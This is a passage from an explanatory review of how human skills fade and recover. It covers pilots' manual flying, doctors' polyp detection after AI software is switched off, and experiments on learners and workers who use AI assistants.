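Procedural skills fade faster but are often cheaper to practise. In a 1969 experiment, 60 army trainees learned to operate a missile launch panel on a working copy, a copy without power or a reproduction. All three groups remembered the procedure equally well and needed equal amounts of retraining. In another study, people learned to run a conveyor painting line, which involved 83 steps and 24 numerical settings. Some practised on the equipment and others with pencil and paper, and neither group had lost a significant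 amount of skill after 70 days. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could practise navigation and fault-finding on computer-based simulators, which cost far less than a full cockpit.

Whether to practise the whole task or its parts also depends on the skill. In experiments from the 1960s, practising the whole task worked best for following a moving target, and practising parts worked best for a procedure. The benefit of this practice shrank as the original training got longer, and disappeared after ten days of training. Experienced professionals may therefore need refreshers less often than recent trainees, although ten days of laboratory training is very different from a career.

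Tests can also refresh skills. In another missile-panel experiment, people who had been tested after four weeks did better at six weeks than people taking their first test then. Airline check flights may have the same effect if they include the skill that is fading.

### How often to practise

A simple schedule starts from the average rate at which people lose accuracy in movement skills, 0.08 SD a month. If an airline wants to keep the loss below 0.25 SD, the longest gap between sessions is

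0.25 / 0.08 = 3.1 months

So pilots would need to practise about every three months. The loss would reach 0.24 SD just before each session.

This assumes that each session restores the full level. Suppose instead that a session restores only a share r of whatever the pilot has lost, and that t months pass between sessions. The leftovers then build up until each session removes as much as the gap adds, and the loss just before a session settles at

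loss = 0.08 × t / r

| Months between sessions | Loss if sessions restore everything | Loss if they restore three quarters | Loss if they restore half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 SD | 0.11 SD | 0.16 SD |
| 2 | 0.16 SD | 0.21 SD | 0.32 SD |
| 3 | 0.24 SD | 0.32 SD | 0.48 SD |
| 6 | 0.48 SD | 0.64 SD | 0.96 SD |

If sessions restore only half of the loss, pilots need to practise about every six weeks to stay within 0.25 SD. The experiment with 38 novices suggests that the size of a session affects how much it restores. Five runs brought the novices back to their end-of-training level after two months, but not after three.

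Mental skills would need more frequent sessions. Arthur and colleagues found that they fade roughly one and a half times as fast as movement skills. At that ratio, they would fade by 0.12 SD a month, and even perfect sessions would be needed every two months.

The bigger problem is that Tatel found losses start at about 0.25 SD even after very short gaps. If a first attempt after any pause is that much worse, no practice schedule, however frequent, can keep the loss on that attempt below 0.25 SD. A pilot whose autopilot has just failed can't warm up first, so a standard that allows a larger loss would be more realistic.

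### Rules and advice on hand-flying

The rules leave much up to airlines and pilots. In the United States, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight if they carry no passengers. To fly by instruments, which is more mentally demanding, they can't go more than six months without flying. Casner and colleagues trace this difference to early research that found mental skills fade faster.

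The rule that airline pilots make three take-offs and landings in 90 days is close to the three-month schedule above, but take-offs and landings are the wrong thing to measure. Haslbeck's captains were landing at more than three times that rate, and a quarter still failed the test. A pilot can satisfy the rule with flights on which the autopilot does nearly everything until the last few minutes, and the rule doesn't require her to navigate or find a fault.

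*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reports that pilots have proficiency checks about once a year, but the rules don't require regular manual practice in between. The checks usually include only brief hand-flying within a larger scenario. Regulators have mostly relied on advice. In 2013, EASA recommended that airlines include manual flying in recurrent training and encourage it on ordinary flights. In 2017, the FAA recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as is safe.

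Pilots do not always hand-fly when given the chance. Airlines monitor flight data for deviations, and Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid hand-flying because they don't want to trigger an alert. Hand-flying would keep their skills up, but it makes their flying look less accurate while they practice. An airline could address this by ignoring small deviations on flights that the pilot has declared as practice.

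Pilots are also poor judges of when they need practice. Haslbeck and colleagues note that Gillen's pilots rated their own flying higher than their simulator performance justified. Lubold and colleagues found gaps between what pilots thought they had done and what they did. Practicing on a fixed schedule is probably safer than waiting until pilots feel rusty.

Regular practice isn't always the best use of money. A 1973 survey of US Army aviators suggested that letting pilots with other duties stop flying, and then retraining them before they returned, would produce better pilots for less than keeping them flying occasionally. That can work if the army knows months ahead who will fly, but an airline pilot needs her skills without notice when the automation fails.

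## Experienced professionals after AI assistance is switched off

Colonoscopy seems to be the only field in which several research groups have measured how well experienced professionals work without AI after getting used to it. Polyp-marking software suits such studies because hospitals can switch it off and continue performing colonoscopies. Hospitals also already track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

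Studies in Poland, Norway and Japan have looked for a fall in such rates, and only the Polish study found one. The studies tested doctors at different points, though, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### Poland: a fall within three months

The 19 doctors whom Budzyń and colleagues studied had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to adjust to the software. The detection rate on unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the estimate.

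The main objection is that the patients changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people off their waiting lists. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some bias probably remains.

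Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suspects the doctors were tired. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with the software on. But these were all diagnostic, and the doctors had presumably stopped doing screening examinations, so their total workload probably grew by much less.

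The results with the software on cast some doubt on the claim of lost skill. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. Their own searching may have deteriorated by more than the software could make up for, but it's at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Chance may also have inflated the starting rates. A centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will usually do worse in the next three, even if skill hasn't changed (regression to the mean). The two centres with the highest starting rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points, while the other two started at about 22% and fell by roughly 4 points and 1 point. The pattern was similar among the doctors. The five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%,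 a change small enough to be due to chance.

Another objection, that some measures hardly moved, is weaker than it looks. The number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed the same. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, about as much as the detection rate, which fell by 21%. The fall in adenomas per examination is harder to distinguish from chance because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. The doctors found only about 49 advanced adenomas before and 41 after, far too few to reveal a decline of a fifth.

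The most helpful missing figure is withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. If the doctors had withdrawn faster, the cause would probably be haste or reliance on the software. If they had taken just as long and still found less, a loss of skill would be more plausible. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say it was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

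### Norway: no change after the software was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI assistance, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, judged by eye.

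| Phase | Experienced doctors | Inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With the software | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After its removal | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept part of their gain mostly because three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and those three had found polyps less often than the other four from the start. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of examinations before the software was introduced and 38.8% after it was switched off.

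Pedersen and colleagues compare the Norwegian result with the Polish one and suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during months when they used the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors did theirs after they had stopped using it altogether. A decline that occurs during use and fades after the software is removed would explain both findings.

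The trial can't show whether the doctors got worse and then recovered or never got worse at all, because they had the software on throughout the middle phase and nobody measured how they would have done without it. The experienced doctors quite likely never got worse, since they found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues think these doctors may have been unenthusiastic about the software, and if they ignored it, they would not have come to depend on it.

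The trial could also have missed a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so a doctor who began to miss only those would score as well as before. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 examinations each in the last phase. If they did badly in the first week and then recovered, the average would hide the early drop, which is essential data for studying recovery.

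### Japan: three years without a decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a single centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed the software in half of its examination rooms, so unaided work continued alongside aided work. The arrangement was similar in Poland, but it lasted three months there instead of three years. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

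Researchers tracked adenoma detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when a doctor does better than a set standard and falls when the doctor does worse. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept up a high detection rate in the rooms without it. Doctors who had started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms.

This is the most direct evidence against the Polish finding, but the study can't rule out that the software slowed the doctors' improvement. Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software.

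*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without the software, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. That would be a serious fault, but it would concern what doctors do while using the software. Sicker patients may also have ended up in the rooms without the software, despite the matching, which would make the unaided detection rate overstate the doctors' skill.

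| Study | When researchers measured unaided work | Change in unaided detection | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | During three months of use, on days with the software off | 28.4% to 22.4% | Whether the patients or the doctors changed |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Before use and after removal | 28.3% to 27.2% (experienced) and 31.9% to 36.3% (inexperienced) | Whether there was a loss during use to recover from |
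| Okumura and colleagues | During three years of use, in rooms without the software | No decline | Whether doctors would have improved more without it |

No study followed the same doctors through both a decline in skill and a recovery. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not show how large or lasting the harm is.

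### Too fast for forgetting

Even if the Polish doctors did get worse, forgetting is an unlikely cause, because they did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI, about 34 per doctor. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that are consistent with a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. In one, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when polyp-marking software was on. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Expecting support can't remove a skill, so those doctors must have been examining the images differently.

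Doctors who search differently when they use AI are not necessarily making less effort. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call one form of this change skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the bowel wall, which helps the software and may well help the patient. If she divides her effort the same way without the software, nobody is searching closely for polyps. She would have to notice this and change back, which is easier than relearning how to recognise a flat adenoma but doesn't happen automatically.

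### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Experiments with ordinary adults have produced an even faster drop in unaided performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some had an AI assistant in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

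In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone with the assistant could pass that test without knowing fractions. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group.

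The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that later vanished, in case the disappearance was distracting. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6: the AI group solved 71% of the problems and the control group solved 77%. The AI group skipped slightly more problems (10% compared with 7%), but that difference could be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

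A gap of 6 points is 0.20 SD on this test. At the average rate of decay for accuracy, 0.08 SD a month, a loss that large would take two and a half months of complete disuse. Here the gap appeared within 15 minutes, on arithmetic these people had learned at school, so they can't have forgotten how to do it.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that some people in the AI group gave up sooner. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. But giving up explains only part of the gap. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the control group solved about 83%.

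Missed practice probably explains some of the rest. The control group had just worked through 11 similar problems by hand and seen the correct answer after each mistake, while most of the AI group had not done much arithmetic. In the AI group, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had not used the assistant solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison is not randomised.

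Other experiments also suggest that people who rely on AI miss practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The people who never asked for help had improved a lot since the first round, so the others may have improved less rather than lost skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that discouraged people from leaving whole answers to the AI brought their unaided scores close to those of people who had never had AI help.

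Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately after removing the assistant and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They also warn that years of such effects could be hard to reverse. That is possible, but their data contain no evidence for or against it, and a drop that appears within minutes may disappear just as quickly.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks in which people judged claims with AI help. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI fell from week to week. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, showed no detectable improvement, but it is unclear from the description whether it fell. If it did not, the harm was mostly a short-lived effect of having just used the AI. A professional who uses AI all day may do most of her unaided work in that state, and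 so perform badly without any permanent loss of skill.

### Radiology, programming and writing

Nobody seems to have published a study that retested practising radiologists, programmers or writers without AI after they had used it. The nearest evidence in radiology is *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), which tracked how often radiologists rejected positive findings from software that flags pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). They rejected 30% in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed level. They may have become dependent on the software, or they may have learned, correctly, when to trust it. Someone would have to test them on scans with the software off to tell which.

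*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, says there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their profession. For software engineering, Margondai and colleagues found only industry data and programmers' own reports. For writing, they discuss a brain-recording experiment with 54 people whose main findings were about brain activity, participants' sense of owning their essays and their ability to quote from them. They treat it as suggestive at most, partly because other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis.

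Concern about skill loss exceeds the evidence for it. Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, an American hospital system, telling a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Discomfort is a poor measure of skill, as the pilots who overrated their own flying show, but it may lead people to avoid working unaided and so lose practice.

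### Practising with the software off

The usual proposal is to schedule AI-off sessions, in which people do ordinary work or simulations without the software. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend them for qualified staff, along with separate records of how well people perform with and without AI. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, recommend them for trainees. The proposal assumes that people lose skills because they stop practicing them. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that deskilling is the easiest harm of AI in medical training to remedy, at least in principle, because it only requires restoring the practice that AI displaced.

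The Polish study gives reason to doubt that scheduled AI-off sessions are enough to preserve skill. Its doctors had the software off for 47% of their examinations, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection still fell. If they lost skill, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. The fall may instead have come from differences between the patients, in which case the study provides no evidence that the doctors needed AI-off sessions. The Japanese doctors also did a large share of their work unaided and did not decline, so such practice may have worked for them, but nobody there compared different amounts of it.

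AI-off sessions would do more good if doctors used them to change how they search. A doctor reviewing recorded examinations with known answers would see which polyps she had overlooked, and a supervisor could tell her if she had begun to withdraw the camera too fast. Recordings also put no patients at risk, and a hospital that believes in its software will hesitate to switch it off for real patients. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred with the software on than with it off during the same months, but that difference may be due to chance, and other studies have found no benefit in routine use.

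Another approach is to keep the software on but have the radiologist read each scan alone before seeing the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules, reports that this added about 78 seconds per case, while showing the marks from the start saved about 11 seconds, though neither figure was statistically significant. Reading first gives the radiologist unaided practice and immediate, if imperfect, feedback on every case, and it should prevent the habit of waiting for a mark. No one has tested whether it preserves skill over the years, and busy departments will be tempted to show the marks from the start. The approach is harder to use in live colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to inspect the same stretch of bowel twice.

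Some doctors question whether every unaided skill is worth maintaining. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive quoted by Tanner, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. His example supports letting a skill go when a better way of handling failures has replaced it. Polyp detection does not yet have such a replacement for when the software is down.

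### A study that could measure recovery

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in random order. To measure recovery, a trial would also need to test unaided skill repeatedly, while the doctors use AI and after they stop.

A trial could start with doctors who have never used polyp-marking software and measure their unaided detection for a few months. It would then randomly assign them to use the software for every examination over the next year or two or to continue without it. The group without the software would show how much unaided detection changes anyway. The trial would need to run for a year or two because experienced doctors don't forget much in three months.

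Live examinations alone would be too slow to show recovery, because a habit could come and go before researchers had enough data to detect it. To distinguish a detection rate of 22.4% from one of 28.4% with the usual 80% chance of success, they need about 820 examinations at each rate. Nineteen doctors doing 24 examinations a month each, roughly the Polish pace, would take almost two months to reach 820.

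The doctors should also search recorded examinations with known polyps every few months, with a new set each time so that they can't remember the answers. People concentrate when they know they are being tested, so the recordings would show what a doctor can still do, while live examinations with the software off would show what she does on an ordinary day. If only her live detection fell, the cause would be a habit of relying on the software, but if her scores on the recordings fell too, she would have lost skill.

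After the software is removed for good, the researchers would test the doctors on the first day, then weekly, then monthly, and record every unaided examination they do between tests. Recovery within days would suggest that the doctors had formed a habit, whereas gradual recovery would suggest that their skill had faded. The number of examinations each doctor needed to regain her old level would be the first real measure of how much practice it takes to relearn a medical skill that AI had taken over. Comparison with doctors who never used the software would show whether that old level is still good enough.

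Hospitals could run a simpler version of this study whenever they stop using a system. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried polyp-marking software for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and stopped using it. A unit that drops such software after several years would only need to keep recording each doctor's detection rates and withdrawal times from the first day without it.

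## People who never learned the skill without AI

The Polish endoscopists had decades of experience before they used polyp-marking software. A doctor who trains with the software from her first day has no earlier skill to relearn, a problem called never-skilling. She would need the full original training to find polyps alone.

Suppose it takes 600 hours of practice to become good at finding faults in computer programs. A programmer who once had the skill and can relearn it in 75% less time needs 150 hours, while someone who has always let AI find the faults needs all 600. At four hours a week, relearning takes about nine months and learning for the first time takes almost three years.

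The real difference is probably smaller, because people who work with AI usually pick something up. One could measure how much in the same way as savings, by giving them the training that complete beginners get and counting the hours:

head start = (beginner's time − AI user's time) / beginner's time

Nobody seems to have published a study measuring how much, if at all, years of working with AI shorten the training people need to do the same work without it. Researchers have instead compared how much people learn with and without AI, mostly over an hour or a few weeks.

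Never-skilling is also harder to notice than deskilling, because when a trainee doctor never learned a skill, there is no earlier performance to compare his work with. His work may look as good as anyone's while he is using the software.

### Good work and little learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, to learn it. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

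People with the assistant scored an average of 50% and those without it 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin. The paper itself gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, so the average person with the assistant scored at about the 23rd percentile of those without it. People with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

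The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Four of the 26 people without the assistant did not finish the second task, while everyone with it did.

More than half of these people, though, had been programming for at least seven years. They were adding one library to a skill they already had, and most could probably make up the difference in an afternoon. The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, and Anthropic leaves open whether it predicts long-term skill.

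*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils, who were at an earlier stage of learning. The trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Some classes practised with an open chatbot, some with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

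| Group | Marks in practice, compared with no AI | Marks in the exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

The percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, the chatbot group averaged about 50. The guided tutor prevented this harm. Its users more than doubled their practice marks but did no better in the exam than classmates who had practised without AI. Marks earned with AI were therefore almost useless as a measure of learning. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

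Even a pupil who learned nothing in those sessions could repeat them in six hours, so a gap of this size is quick to close soon afterwards. But later topics in mathematics depend on earlier ones. A pupil who skipped the practice in every topic for four years would have to go back through all of them, and by then she would probably have left the school that could have taught her.

With AI, adults can also do skilled work without learning how. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom could code little or not at all, did data science tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants to work with ChatGPT or with ordinary web resources, and 487 completed both of their 90-minute tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction.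 On coding, they did about as well as the firm's data scientists working without AI.

All the consultants then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the others. This doesn't show that ChatGPT prevented learning, because the comparison group had not learned more. The questions were also a rough test, since one was about the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which has little to do with cleaning a dataset.

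The trial does show that output can be misleading about skill, since a manager who saw only the code would have taken these consultants for trained analysts. They also became worse at judging the tool. For problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve, they estimated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did.

### How learners use the help

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

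| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
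| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people with no assistant. The groups were tiny, however, and people chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Newer tools that write and test whole programs by themselves make it even easier to skip the work, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to do more harm to learning.

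The logic-puzzle experiment described earlier is closer to a causal test because its researchers randomly varied the point penalty for using AI hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 adults practised with no AI, with hints that carried a small penalty, or with hints that carried a larger one. Between the first and last unaided rounds, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, those with the larger penalty by 1.66, and those with the smaller penalty by 1.32, about two thirds of the gain made without AI.

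This is weak evidence, because a difference of that size between the cheap-hint and no-AI groups could fairly easily arise by chance. In the last round, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-hint group was slower, taking 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for people who had practised alone. The more consistent finding is that people who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more. After the researchers allowed for this, how often people asked made no clear difference.

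Rewarding learners for doing the work themselves may not be enough to reduce their reliance on AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Some of those with the assistant earned 10 points for a correct answer reached with no more than general guidance, 5 if they used an intermediate result and 1 if they asked for the whole solution. The points did not change how often people asked for answers or how well they did on the test afterwards.

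Showing some participants a message between problems about how much help they had asked for, and what that meant for their skill, worked better. It roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test by 51%. Someone who would otherwise have got 60% of the test right would get about 69%. Many learners apparently don't notice that they are skipping practice, which would also fit the overconfidence of the Turkish pupils.

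A ban on AI is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings, and the researchers eventually recorded everyone's screen. These participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning, and a trainee surgeon would probably follow the rule more often. But a school or employer that relies on trainees to practise without AI can expect some of them to use it.

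### Novices who learned from AI

The best evidence against never-skilling comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained most. New agents who had it from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

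The AI assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, which let the researchers see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had used it for only a month handled chats about as fast as they had before getting it. After three months of use, agents were faster during outages than they had been before getting it. This gain appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

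The breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise. The researchers also knew only how long each chat lasted during a breakdown, not whether the agent solved the problem. Agents who followed the suggestions may simply have been more eager to learn. Even so, the results are hard to explain if people learn nothing from AI-assisted work.

The agents kept some skill, while the Turkish pupils did worse. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests this is because an agent who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts, whereas a pupil who copies a solution skips the exercise. Neither study tested this explanation.

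It may also matter that a good reply shows most of the skill of writing one. An agent who reads hundreds of them learns how good agents write, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show the method in the same way. By this reasoning, a box drawn round a flat polyp might teach a trainee to recognise the next one. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors showed no clear lasting gain, but each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and a beginner has more to learn from the boxes.

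### Whether AI could make late learning cheaper

Someone who never learned a skill still has to spend time practicing it, but AI might provide some of the teaching. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people algebra and statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without hints, though the difference between the two kinds of hint could be chance. Human tutors have to do a lot of work to write hints, so using ChatGPT would save much of that work if the result holds for longer courses.

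Larger trials of AI tutors in schools have had mixed results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms spent about half of their mathematics lessons using a version of Google's chatbot that asks guiding questions. These pupils finished 0.26 SD ahead of the others, although the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49. The chatbot replaced ordinary lessons instead of adding to them, so these pupils learned more in the same time.

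The teachers planned each lesson, had pupils work in pairs on a shared device and led a discussion afterwards, and Google considers their role essential. Google was also evaluating its own product, though an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen pupils used Khan Academy's online exercises, with its AI tutor, during remedial mathematics sessions. Pupils were largely left to decide how much to use the tutor, and most rarely consulted it. The pupils in the trial gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, much like pupils who use Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil but that "most students don't use it that way". LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which pupils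 averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the two half-hour sessions their schools expected.

People who try to learn a skill late will mostly have no teacher to plan the lessons, which makes them more like the pupils in Tennessee. They may also start out weak, and weaker pupils in Sierra Leone gained less. Google estimated that the benefit grew by 0.195 SD for each SD higher a pupil started, so a pupil who began 1 SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. But an adult who needs the skill for her job has a better reason to use the tutor than a twelve-year-old in a remedial class.

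How much people learn from an AI tutor also depends on its design. AI Cosmos is a learning environment that puts people in realistic scenarios instead of just answering their questions. In a study built around the bar exam, *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports an immediate learning gain 0.56 SD larger than with an ordinary chatbot. The environment's advantage over a chatbot told to act as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34 SD, and could be due to chance.

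None of these researchers counted the hours that learners needed to reach a professional standard, and none studied skills like diagnosis. For such skills, AI may help most by giving quick feedback on practice cases. Trainees would still have to examine the cases themselves, so AI is more likely to lower the cost of instructors than to eliminate most of the training hours.

### Fewer beginners at work

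People learn much of their professional skill in a first job, so some may also fail to learn because nobody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

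This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to support their own work. The jobs that are closing to beginners may therefore also be the ones that would give a newly hired beginner the least practice.

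Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed jobs diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education that different jobs require, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which leans towards large firms. Rising interest rates are a less convincing explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

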